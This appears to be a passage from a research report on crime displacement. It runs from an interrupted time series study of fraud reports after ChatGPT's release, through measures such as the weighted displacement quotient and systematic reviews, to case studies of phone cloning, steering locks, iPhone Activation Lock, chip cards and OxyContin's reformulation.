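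Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a line to the weekly reports before an event and asks whether the level or the slope changes afterwards:

reports = a + b × (weeks since the start) + c × (0 before the release, 1 after) + d × (weeks since the release)

Here c is the sudden jump and d is the change in the weekly trend. Weekly reports to AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million, about 24 percent above the level the earlier trend had reached. Weekly reports to Chainabuse jumped by 722, or about 76 percent. Both jumps were statistically significant.

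The trends are less striking. Reports to AbuseIPDB grew by about 14,000 a week before the release and were roughly flat afterwards. Scam reports seemed to grow faster after the release, by an extra ten a week, but the increase was no longer significant once Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin and the correlation between successive weeks.

A new tool would more naturally produce a gradual rise than a sudden jump, which would have required criminals to find ChatGPT, learn to use it and put it to work almost at once. The attacks people report to AbuseIPDB are also often automatic and need no fluent writing. Changes in reporting could explain the jump more easily, for example if a few large organisations connected their systems to the site.

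Luu and Samuel had no control series, meaning a similar set of reports that ChatGPT could not have affected, so their estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened around the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that November, which may have led more people to report scams, and controlling for the price of Bitcoin does not rule this out. Luu and Samuel themselves advise caution about cause and effect.

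Researchers could learn little about modified models from even a sound estimate, because Meta's LLaMA, which gave hobbyists a strong model to alter, leaked about three months after the break. To measure the effect of modified models on crime, they would need to know which tool offenders used in each case, and Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely name the model.

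## Displacement and diffusion of benefits: definitions and measurement

A fraudster who loses access to one AI model may switch to another or give up. Criminologists have studied the same choice among burglars and street offenders since the 1970s, and their findings depend heavily on what they measure and where.

Suppose burglars on a housing estate use alleys to reach the back doors of homes and break in. The council puts locked gates across the alleys, and burglaries fall from 100 a year to 60. The other 40 may have been prevented, or they may have happened elsewhere or in another form.

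### Six ways for crime to move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* has a list of five changes that an offender can make in order to carry on. A burglar who finds the alleys gated could change:

- Place: he burgles the next estate, where the alleys are open.
- Time: residents lock the gates only at night, so he comes in the afternoon.
- Target: he breaks into shops instead of homes.
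- Method: he forces front doors.
- Offence: he robs people in the street.

Some criminologists count offender displacement as another type, in which one burglar stops and another takes his place. The Center prefers to call this replacement, because nobody has changed his behaviour to get round the control. Replacement is more likely after an arrest, which leaves the alleys open to the next burglar, than after the council installs gates, which the next burglar would also face.

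A burglar can change place, target and method at once, for example by crossing town and forcing the front door of a shop.

Robert Barr and Ken Pease distinguished benign displacement, which leaves matters better than before the control was introduced, from malign displacement, which leaves them worse. Displacement of burglary would be benign if the burglars took to stealing from garden sheds, or spread their burglaries over many homes instead of returning to the same few victims. It would be malign if they moved on to housing for elderly people or began threatening residents with knives.

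Counting crimes does not always show whether displacement is benign or malign. If the gates prevented 40 burglaries but led to ten street robberies, the change would be malign only if a robbery did more than four times as much harm as a burglary. Evaluators can use official estimates of what each type of crime costs its victims and the public, but these estimates have to assign a monetary value to fear and injury.

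### Diffusion of benefits

Gates can also protect homes that do not have them. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for the spread of a control's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or times it covers. Earlier researchers had called such effects halos, free rides or bonuses. Clarke and Weisburd identified two mechanisms.

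The first is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate their risk of capture. If the council put cameras on a few of the gates, a burglar who did not know which ones might avoid the whole estate. When a bus operator in the north of England fitted working cameras to two of its 80 buses and dummies to three, vandalism fell sharply on all 80. Publicity probably helped, since the operator had taken a camera bus round local schools and the cameras had led to some well-publicised arrests. At the New Jersey warehouse where security staff counted camcorders every day, thefts of radar detectors and portable CD players, which nobody counted, fell as well.

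The second is discouragement, in which offenders decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort, even if the risk of capture is no higher. If the council gated half the alleys, a burglar could not count on finding an open one and might stop making the trip. Clarke and Weisburd use this mechanism to explain the results of a project that Pease evaluated on a British public housing estate, where burglars had been taking cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The project removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the estate, perhaps because burglars could no longer assume that the next house had a coin meter. The project included other measures too, so removing the meters may not explain the whole fall.

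The mechanism probably affects how long the benefit lasts. Deterrence that relies on offenders overestimating the risk ends when they discover the true risk, as happened in some crackdowns on drunk driving. Discouragement should last as long as easy targets remain scarce.

### The weighted displacement quotient

To compare the crime that moved with the crime that a control prevented, Bowers and Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient in 2003, ten years before their guide to hot products. It uses crime counts from three areas, before (0) and after (1) the control. A is the treated area, B is a nearby area where displaced crime would probably go, and C is a similar area that the control should not affect:

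quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

On the gated estate, A fell from 100 burglaries to 60. Suppose that B, the next estate, rose from 100 to 110, and that C, a similar estate across town, stayed at 200:

- Top: 110/200 − 100/200 = 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05
- Bottom: 60/200 − 100/200 = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20
- Quotient: 0.05 / −0.20 = −0.25

The gates prevented 40 burglaries on the estate, but ten more took place on the next estate, so the town had 30 fewer overall. A quarter of the gain was displaced, which gives a quotient of −0.25. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement was smaller than the gain, and one below −1 means that it was larger. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. If burglaries on the next estate had fallen by ten, to 90, the quotient would have been +0.25.

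Dividing by C allows for changes that affect the whole town. If burglaries in C had fallen by a fifth, from 200 to 160, those in A and B would each have fallen to 80 without the gates. The gates would then have prevented only 20 burglaries on the estate, while the next estate had 30 more than expected. The quotient would be −1.5 and the town would have had ten more burglaries than expected, although the counts for A and B are the same as in the earlier calculation.

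In a guide for police published by the US Justice Department's COPS Office, the criminologist Rob Guerette analyses a project in a deprived part of Lancashire, England. After the project, crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, but rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The project therefore prevented about 131 crimes, 104 in the target area and 27 nearby. Guerette prints a quotient of 0.41, but his counts give 0.26, which still indicates diffusion.

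The quotient does not include a test of whether a change could be due to chance. If burglaries on the next estate occurred at random at a steady average of 100 a year, the count would differ by ten or more from one year to the next about half the time. The rise from 100 to 110 could therefore be random variation. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, Cahill (2011) treats the quotient as a descriptive measure that can show possible displacement but not its absolute size.

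The quotient can also give absurd results when the control has little effect. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, evaluated seven weeks of extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey. During the patrols, violent crime rose by 7.7 percent in the target area and 6.6 percent in the rest of the city, so the denominator was almost zero. The quotient came out at −108.5, which would normally mean enormous displacement, although violent crime in the nearby area had fallen by more than half. For vehicle crime it was +2.3, which would normally mean strong diffusion. But vehicle crime had fallen by 44 percent in the rest of the city and by 5 percent or less in the target and nearby areas. Both areas did worse than the rest of the city, so both parts of the fraction had the same sign and the quotient was positive. For this reason Bowers and Johnson advise looking for displacement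 only where the control reduced crime in the target area.

The result also depends on which area the evaluator chooses as B. Ten extra burglaries are noticeable on an estate that normally has 100, but not in a district that normally has 2,000. If B is too small, displaced burglaries may fall outside it and end up in C, which makes the measure look more effective than it was. Ratcliffe and Breen recommend drawing the boundary with local knowledge, since a river or a rival gang's territory may stop offenders from going further. If the nearest similar estate is on the far side of an industrial area, burglars may be more likely to move there than to the area next door.

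### What the reviews found

Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 studies and found some displacement in 33 of them and none in 22. Six of those 22 reported diffusion. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational measures and found 102 that examined displacement or diffusion, or gave enough data for someone else to do so. Many of these covered several types of crime or several areas, which gave 574 observations. Of these, 26 percent showed signs of displacement and 27 percent showed signs of diffusion.

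| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal (time) | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Spatial (place) | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Tactical (method) | 49 | 22% | 12% |

Displacement and diffusion are about equally common in the overall figures only because nearly half the observations concern place. In the other four rows together, 84 of 300 observations (28 percent) showed signs of displacement and 52 (17 percent) showed signs of diffusion. This is a reason for caution in applying the overall figures to crimes in which distance hardly matters. The highest displacement rate, for time, is based on only 11 of 31 observations. Evaluators may also have checked for a change of time mainly where they already suspected one, which would raise the rate.

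These percentages measure how often crime moved, not how much of it moved. Only 13 of the studies had the data for a net estimate, which compares spatial displacement and diffusion with the crime reduction in the treated area. When crime moved in these studies, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the amount the intervention prevented, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement.

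*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) asked the same question about police work such as patrols and crackdowns. The review found 44 studies, of which 16 had enough data to combine. For each area, it divided crimes before by crimes after, then divided the result by the same ratio for the control area. A figure above 1 means crime fell more than in the control area. The gated estate would score 1.67 and the estate next to it 0.91.

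Some studies allowed several comparisons. Using the most favourable ones, Bowers and colleagues found averages of 1.39 for treated areas and 1.14 for nearby areas. Using the least favourable ones, they found 1.15 and 1.04, and 1.04 is too close to 1 to distinguish from no change. So crime near police operations probably stayed level or fell a little. Arrests could explain some of this, because an offender in custody cannot commit crimes nearby. Bowers and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, since reviews of locks, gates and similar measures show much the same pattern.

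Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, studied measures covering areas larger than a few streets. In the 20 studies they could combine, crime fell significantly where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. In 2022, the European Crime Prevention Network still called displacement the exception in its briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*

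The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share some authors and studies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews of this kind, has given both Bowers and colleagues and Telep and colleagues a confidence rating of "Low".

### What the reviews could miss

Evaluators usually look for displacement and diffusion of benefits in a ring around the treated area, and most evaluations follow events for less than two years. Bowers, Johnson and a colleague studied alley gates and found that burglars started using front doors and other entry points more often, but not immediately, so an evaluation that ended early would have missed the change. Burglary in the area still fell substantially.

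Most of the counts also give every result equal weight, whether it is ten extra burglaries or a thousand, and they include studies too small to detect displacement as evidence against it. Guerette and Bowers recorded only whether a study's figures were "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies had designs too weak to show what caused a change.

Some displaced crime never appears in the statistics that evaluators use. Guerette accepts in his guide that offenders may move to another police force's area, to shoplifting, which victims seldom report, or to internet fraud, which is hard to detect. The reviews may therefore underestimate displacement. Pease made the point more strongly. If the burglars behind the 40 missing burglaries turned instead to robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing in various parts of the city, all 40 crimes would have moved, but each total would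 change too little to distinguish from normal variation.

The reviewers accept these limits and have called for studies that follow individual offenders, but they do not think the gaps justify the belief that crime simply moves. They argue, among other things, that most offenders commit crimes close to home, so displacement should be easiest to find in the surrounding streets, where evaluators have looked. This argument works well for burglary but less well for fraud, because a fraudster can switch to a victim in another country without travelling.

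The reviewers also note that evaluators overlook diffusion. In the 44 policing studies, the outcome was unknown in 7 percent for displacement and in 52 percent for diffusion. Diffusion can make a successful measure look like a failure if the benefits reach the control area. When London Underground installed cameras at some stations, thefts and robberies also fell at stations nearby. The evaluators, who included Clarke, treated this as a coincidence that complicated their comparison, but he and Weisburd later suggested that it could have been diffusion.

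Another reply is a thought experiment by the criminologist Nick Tilley, who asked whether crime would rise if everybody removed their existing security. If it would, that security must be preventing some crime and not just moving it. This is a persuasive argument against the idea that all crime moves, but it cannot show how much crime any one measure displaces.

The evidence is therefore fairly good that increases in crime on surrounding streets do not usually offset the reductions from measures such as gates. There is much less evidence on whether offenders switch to other types of crime, or on what happens after the first two years.

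### Motivation, familiarity and opportunity

An average displacement rate is little help to a council deciding whether to gate a particular estate. Guerette's guide, also on the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing website, lists three factors for judging whether crime is likely to move in a given case.

Motivation is how much the offender wants or needs to carry on. A burglar who steals every day to pay for heroin, or who burgles for a living, is likely to look for another way to get the money. A teenager who tried a back door because the alley was open will probably go home. The best-known evidence comes from Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright's interviews with convicted burglars in Britain. *Constraints to Burglary* (1984) drew on 128 people convicted of burgling homes. In a book published the same year, Bennett and Wright reported that 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another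 target if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day.

The true displacement rate could be lower than 43 percent, because some burglars who look for another target will not find one, or higher, because some who give up for the day may try again the next. The figure also comes only from burglars the police had caught, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they did.

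Familiarity is how well the offender knows the alternatives. A burglar knows the streets around his home and workplace, and he knows how to force a back door. On a strange estate he does not know which homes are empty or how to get away quickly, and a different kind of crime may need skills he lacks. The criminologist John Eck coined the term "familiarity decay" for the idea that displacement becomes less likely with distance from an offender's usual places. Even a determined burglar needs time to learn a new area, so there should be fewer burglaries for a while. Other offenders can also keep him out. In Jersey City, New Jersey, people who sold drugs or sex told researchers that they would not move to certain areas because of the danger from others who controlled those areas.

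Opportunity means that suitable alternatives exist nearby. If the next estate has open alleys and similar homes, the burglar can easily move there. If the council gates the alleys on both estates, he has to go further or do something different. The alternative also has to give him what he wanted from the original crime. Someone who burgles for cash may turn to robbery, but he is unlikely to take up vandalism.

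The factors depend on one another. An addicted burglar who knows the next estate well will probably go there if its alleys are open. If they are gated too, his addiction may push him towards shoplifting, which he can do almost anywhere. The opportunistic teenager may not go to the next estate even if he knows it and its alleys are open.

Guerette warns that these ideas are largely untested as predictions. Motivation is the easiest of the three to misuse. An evaluator who calls burglars highly motivated because they moved to the next estate has not explained why they moved. The evaluator would need to judge their motivation before the gates went up, for instance from how much of their income came from burglary, and then see whether those who relied on it most were the most likely to move.

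## Results of making phones, cars, payment cards and medicines harder to abuse

Guerette wrote his three factors for police who want to know whether crime will move to another street. When a company makes a product harder to abuse, the offender may not have to travel, so it matters more whether he can easily find a substitute, meaning another target or tool that serves his purpose about as well. That depends largely on coverage, the share of equivalent targets or tools to which the control applies. Phone companies, car makers, banks and a drug company have all introduced such controls, with very different coverage.

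### Cloned mobile phones

American mobile phones of the early 1990s broadcast their identifying numbers whenever they made or received a call. Criminals with scanners waited near airports and hotels, recorded the numbers and programmed them into stolen phones. Calls from these clones went on the original owner's bill. In a related fraud called tumbling, a phone sent stolen numbers at random, which worked best outside the area where the numbers came from. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, put the cost of both frauds at about $800 million a year by 1995.

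The phone companies had good reason to stop phone cloning because they took the fraudulent charges off customers' bills and bore the loss themselves. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Know the products that are CRAVED by thieves*, cloning cost them nearly $450 million in the six months to June 1996. They then introduced several technologies that made phones' numbers harder to steal and clones harder to use, and by December 1999 cloning had almost disappeared. These measures probably covered most phones, because every clone had to connect through a company's own network, where a check could protect old phones as well as new ones.

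The obvious substitute for cloning phones was subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false name. Clarke and colleagues found little sign that offenders moved to it or to other kinds of mobile phone fraud. The Center suggests this was because organised criminals could mass-produce cloned phones but not false accounts.

People in the industry were less sure at the time. *Subscription Fraud Comes Full Circle in Crime Game* (Gregson, 1997) calls subscription fraud the successor to cloning. At the conference Gregson was covering, Melba Martin, a fraud manager at BellSouth Cellular, said that offenders had started with subscription fraud, found cloning easier and were now returning to subscription fraud. In RCR Wireless' *Fraud more difficult to detect as industry advances*, an official of the industry's trade association also said that more ordinary kinds of fraud had replaced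 cloning.

These accounts are compatible with a large net gain. The industry later put its losses from subscription fraud at more than $150 million a year, roughly a fifth of what cloning and tumbling had cost in 1995, and some subscription fraud predated cloning. Total losses are a better test because they include any displaced fraud. In the late 1990s, RCR Wireless quoted a fraud director at the carrier AirTouch who expected total losses of $450 million that year, down from $840 million in 1996. Losses had fallen from 4 percent of revenue to 1.5 percent. The trade association forecast under $200 million for the same year, so the sums are uncertain, but both forecasts imply a large fall.

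### Steering locks

From July 1961, West Germany required an anti-theft device on every new car and every new motorcycle that could reach 25 kilometres an hour. Owners of vehicles already on the road had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. Manufacturers chose a lock that stops the steering wheel from turning. In Britain, car makers agreed with the Home Office to put the same kind of lock on all new cars from January 1971, but owners of older cars did not have to fit one.

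*Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976), the first study to measure the effect of steering-column locks in Britain, sampled London police records for 1969 and 1973. For each year, it took from each of 23 police divisions the last 20 cars recorded as stolen (or all of them, if there were fewer) and the last 20 recorded as taken without the owner's consent. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9 percent of the 1969 sample to 5.1 percent of the 1973 sample, although their share of cars on the road had risen slightly. New commercial vehicles and motorcycles did not have these locks, and their share of thefts in their own class rose from 19 to 22.5 percent. The locks are therefore the most likely reason for the change in cars.

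The risk to a new car fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to an old one nearly doubled. Mayhew and colleagues thought some thieves had turned to easier targets.

Their figures also suggest that displacement explains only part of the rise in thefts of old cars. Together, the two changes in risk imply that thefts per car on the road rose by about half. For every 100 thefts in 1969 (21 of new cars and 79 of old ones), there would have been about 149 in 1973 (8 of new cars and 141 of old ones). Thefts of old cars thus rose by 62, about three times the 21 thefts of new cars in 1969. Car theft was probably rising anyway, so some of those 62 would have happened without the locks.

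The effect in West Germany was immediate. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that motor vehicle thefts were 20 percent lower in 1963, the first full year in which the rule applied to all cars, than in 1960. Mayhew and colleagues had reported a fall of more than 60 percent for cars, but Webb explains that the German police had counted motorcycles in the earlier total and not in the later one. Nobody knows how much of the 20 percent fall was due to cars. It is clearer that the protection lasted, because thefts of cars and other vehicles with four or more wheels kept falling through the 1970s relative to the number on the road.

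Some German thieves seem to have moved to mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70 percent of all vehicle thefts by 1980. The law did not cover the slowest mopeds. Even when a motorcycle had a lock, its handlebars gave a thief more leverage than a steering wheel, and he could lift the front wheel and push the machine away. These thefts fell sharply after West Germany made riders wear helmets, and car theft did not rise again. Clarke and Patricia Harris suggested that fitting locks to every car so quickly had helped to destroy a culture of car theft among young people.

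In Britain, steering column locks spread only as old cars were replaced, and in 1973 only 37 percent of cars in London had them. Mayhew and colleagues expected 81 percent by 1980, and Webb found that the national rate of vehicle theft did level off from about then, rising only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles over the next decade. Thefts from inside vehicles doubled over the same period, from 154 to 319, though Webb attributes part of this to better car stereos and more reporting by victims. A growing share of stolen cars were never recovered, which suggests that the locks deterred joyriders more than professional thieves.

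Car makers fitted electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office report, concluded that steering locks "checked rather than halted" the rise in theft and that immobilisers did more. The researchers could compare countries because each adopted immobilisers at a different speed. According to Russell Webster's summary of the report, thieves at first switched to older cars without immobilisers, and theft fell steeply once most cars had them.

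Farrell and Brown (2015) add that better security reduced joyriding sooner and by more than it reduced theft for resale. Attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, as one would expect if thieves tried several protected cars before giving up.

### Activation Lock on iPhones

Phone networks could block stolen handsets long before Apple did, by adding a phone's serial number (its IMEI) to a shared blacklist. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, explains why this achieved little. An international database had existed for almost twenty years, but in 2012 only eight countries had all their networks connected to it, and another 16 had some of them connected. Thieves could export a blocked phone to a country outside the system or change its IMEI. One study estimated that 5 to 8 percent of phones in use in Britain had altered IMEIs.

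Apple released Activation Lock in September 2013. It lets owners disable a lost phone remotely, and nobody can reactivate the phone without the owner's Apple ID and password. At first owners had to switch the feature on, but Apple made it standard in the iPhone 6 the following year.

WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) quotes New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, as saying that robberies of Apple products had fallen by 19 percent in New York City and 38 percent in San Francisco. Thefts of Samsung products had risen, and he concluded that criminals were choosing phones without a kill switch.

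This displacement appears to have been small, or brief. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) gives figures for the whole of 2014:

| City | iPhone robberies | All mobile phone robberies |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Down 25 percent | Down 16 percent |
| San Francisco | Down 40 percent | Down 27 percent |

Thieves did not simply switch from iPhones to other phones, or the right-hand column would show no change. Robberies of other phones must also have fallen, unless iPhones had made up about two-thirds or more of the phones robbers took. By then, Samsung had put a similar lock on its Galaxy S5 and Google had added one to Android, so locks were spreading beyond iPhones.

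The officials who published these figures were campaigning for the locks, and they could not compare their cities with similar places that lacked them because Apple released the lock everywhere at once. Results from other American cities were less consistent. Priezkalns, in *Smartphone ‘Kill Switch’ Is No Cure for Crime*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* review of the first six months, in which smartphone crime fell in Austin, Oakland and San Francisco but the number of stolen iPhones in Seattle rose by 32 percent. The lock was identical in all four cities, so something else must have strongly influenced the numbers.

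The benefit did not last in London. Reports of phones stolen from people fell by 40 percent in 2014, but in 2024 the city had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* (2026). iDrop News' *London Police Uncover Massive iPhone Smuggling Ring* reports that more than 80 percent of the stolen phones were iPhones.

Many stolen phones end up abroad. In the Metropolitan Police's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*, detectives say that one group sent up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in 2024 and 2025. The force puts this at about 40 percent of phones stolen in London in that period, but Telecompaper's totals for the two years add up to 153,306, which would make it about a quarter. Either share is large for a single group. Chinese buyers pay well for foreign iPhones because these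 lack local government restrictions, according to TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference*.

A phone that nobody can unlock should attract few thieves, but it can still be worth something as parts. Early in 2026 London's Metropolitan Police threatened to ask for legislation unless manufacturers made stolen phones "unusable anywhere in the world" (*Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*). In June the force and Apple agreed to share information on stolen devices. Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (2026) also reports that a significant number of the stolen phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated. This suggests that the lock often works and that thieves take locked phones anyway.

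Phone thefts have started to fall again, from 49,136 in the first eight months of 2025 to 39,793 in the same months of 2026. The fall is hard to attribute to any one measure, because Apple had switched on further protection by default and the police were making many arrests, more than 700 in September alone according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

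### Chip cards and fraud without the card

British banks began replacing magnetic-stripe cards with chip cards in 2004, and chip and PIN became compulsory in 2005. A chip is much harder to copy than a stripe, which should reduce counterfeiting. The PIN should stop someone who finds or steals a card from using it in a shop. Neither prevents card-not-present fraud, which is committed by phone or online, where the buyer only has to give the details printed on the card.

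Electronic Payments International lists losses by type for 2004 and 2008. Later figures come from *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. All sums are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 169.8 | 42.1 | 4.7 |
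| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 109.8 |
| Card not present | 150.8 | 328.4 | 245.8 | 423.5 |

The new system worked in the shops it covered. YourMoney reports that losses on face-to-face purchases in British high streets fell by about £146 million, from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Card-not-present fraud rose by £140 million over the same period, which would cancel nearly all of the gain if all of that fraud had moved from the shops.

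It is unlikely that all card-not-present fraud was displaced from other kinds of card fraud, because people were also buying far more online. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK* reports that online card payments had already grown fivefold since 1999, and card-not-present fraud would have grown with them. The timing still points to some displacement. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that in the first half of 2005, as chip cards spread, card-not-present losses rose by 29 percent while total card fraud fell, and that the banks' payments association attributed this to fraudsters moving online.

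Counterfeiting shows the effect of coverage more clearly. British chip cards also carried a magnetic stripe so that they would work in foreign terminals. Criminals copied the stripes in Britain and used the fakes in countries without chip readers. Fraud abroad nearly doubled in the two years to 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009), and counterfeit losses rose above their level before the chips. They began to fall only in 2009, which the industry attributes to the spread of chip terminals in other countries. The British card hardly changed, but criminals had fewer places to use a copy, and by 2025 counterfeit losses were 97 percent below their 2008 peak.

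Card-not-present fraud also dropped after 2008, when banks began asking online customers for an extra password. But Light Blue Touchpaper reports that the same banks changed their terms to make customers liable for purchases that used the password, and that the official figures leave out losses a bank refuses to refund. Some of the apparent fall may therefore reflect losses that customers bore instead of banks.

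The banks have since added one-time passcodes sent to the customer's phone, and criminals respond by tricking people into reading the codes out. UK Finance counted 1.4 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2016 and 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses hardly changed. This is a partial success for the banks, because offenders now have to deceive more people to steal the same amount, but it has also more than doubled the number of cards that criminals misuse.

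Total fraud losses understate the protection because card spending has grown so much. Fraud losses were 0.14 percent of card turnover in 2004, 0.12 percent in 2008 and 0.057 percent in 2025. If the industry calculated the ratio the same way throughout, a pound spent by card is now less than half as likely to be lost to fraud as it was before the chip.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. People who wanted the whole dose at once could crush the pill and snort or inject it. In 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, and stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies that August.

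*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports national survey figures showing that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin, which acts on the body in much the same way as OxyContin, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 Americans. In a small survey of 153 OxyContin users that the paper cites, 33 percent had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had switched to heroin, while only 3 percent had stopped using drugs.

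Two national trends that change together prove little, so Alpert and colleagues compared states. The new pill should have made most difference where most people had been misusing the old one. In outline, their model is:

heroin death rate = state effect + year effect + b × (state's OxyContin misuse before 2010) × (0 before the new pill, 1 after)

The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs changes that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient b measures whether heroin deaths rose more in high-misuse states after 2010. They did, and before 2010 high- and low-misuse states had almost identical levels and trends. Each percentage-point drop in misuse due to the new pill was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied nationally, the estimate would attribute up to 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010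 and 2013 to the reformulation. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the reformulation's effects on heroin deaths and on other opioid deaths largely offset each other.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result by looking at dates. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month, rising more where heroin had been easier to get. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. This would be −1 on the weighted displacement quotient, meaning that the added heroin deaths cancelled the benefit. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, argue that pushing users into the illegal market later raised the overall overdose rate,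 which would make this a case of malign displacement.

Other researchers doubt that the reformulation did so much. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) points out that earlier studies had ignored generic oxycodone, the same drug from other manufacturers. It estimates that 68 percent of the lost OxyContin use moved to generic pills. Its model reproduces the earlier link between a state's exposure to OxyContin and heroin deaths when generics are left out, but once exposure to generics is added, only that exposure predicts heroin deaths.

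Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, examined 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia, where hydrocodone and generic oxycodone made up most of the opioid pills. Shipments of these pills began to decline about a year after OxyContin was reformulated. The researchers fitted one model in which the trend in illegal-opioid deaths changed after the reformulation and another in which it changed after shipments peaked. The second model fitted better by about 4 to 5 points on the Akaike criterion, a measure of fit on which they counted a difference of 2 points as meaningful. This is respectable evidence about timing in one state, but the effects of two events a year apart are hard to separate, and both may have contributed.

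*The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* notes that heroin also became cheaper, purer and more plentiful in the same period. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had begun to rise slightly in 2007, but argue that this does not explain the sudden break in the trend in 2010.

It is largely undisputed that users switched to other opioids, but researchers disagree about which restriction did the damage. If the critics are right, most users switched to other pills containing the same drug, and many turned to heroin only when the supply of those pills shrank too. This debate concerns people who were already using. Alpert suggested to the American Economic Association that the new pill might eventually reduce the number who start misusing opioids, a benefit that would not show up in a count of deaths over the first few years.

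### Coverage and the case that fits worst

These are judgements, apart from the last column, which summarises the evidence on displacement.

| Control | Coverage | Closest substitute | Offenders' commitment | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on cloned phones | High | False accounts, which take more work | Mixed | Some fraud, far less than the fall |
| Steering locks, West Germany | High for cars | Mopeds | Mostly low | Theft to mopeds |
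| Steering locks, Britain | Low for years | An older car in the same street | Mostly low | Some theft to older cars |
| Activation Lock | Low, then high | Other phones, then sale abroad | High among exporters | A little theft to other phones |
| Chip cards | High in British shops, none online | The same card details online or abroad | High | Probably a lot |
| New OxyContin | One brand | Generic pills and heroin | Very high | Most or all of the harm |

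Displacement was greatest where a control left a close substitute unprotected. The strongest evidence comes from controls whose coverage changed while the offenders and their motives stayed much the same. Losses from counterfeit cards grew until foreign shops had chip readers, then fell sharply. Immobilisers did little to reduce car theft until most cars had them. If one car in five is protected, a thief can simply try the next one, but if four in five are, he has to search and may give up.

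An offender's commitment seems to matter less when a substitute is close at hand. British joyriders had no pressing need to steal a car, yet some switched to older cars because these were parked nearby. Commitment matters more when the substitute is worse or riskier. Few people would choose heroin over a pharmacy pill unless they were addicted.

Six examples are too few to separate the effects of three factors, and they may not be typical, because criminologists know them for their striking results. The reviews that found displacement was usually smaller than the reduction in crime mostly covered streets and buildings, where an offender has to travel to find a substitute. Their average is therefore weak evidence about products like these.

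Activation Lock fits the pattern worst. By 2024 Apple had been building it into every new iPhone for a decade, and Android phones had similar locks. Thieves in London were still taking tens of thousands of iPhones a year, whereas cloning had dwindled once protection was this widespread.

The pattern still holds if coverage includes the ways of profiting from a phone as well as the number of phones protected. The phone companies blocked the only use of a cloned phone, which was making calls on their networks. Apple's Activation Lock covered nearly all the phones and blocked their reactivation, but a thief can still sell a locked phone for parts or send it to a dealer who hopes to get round the lock.

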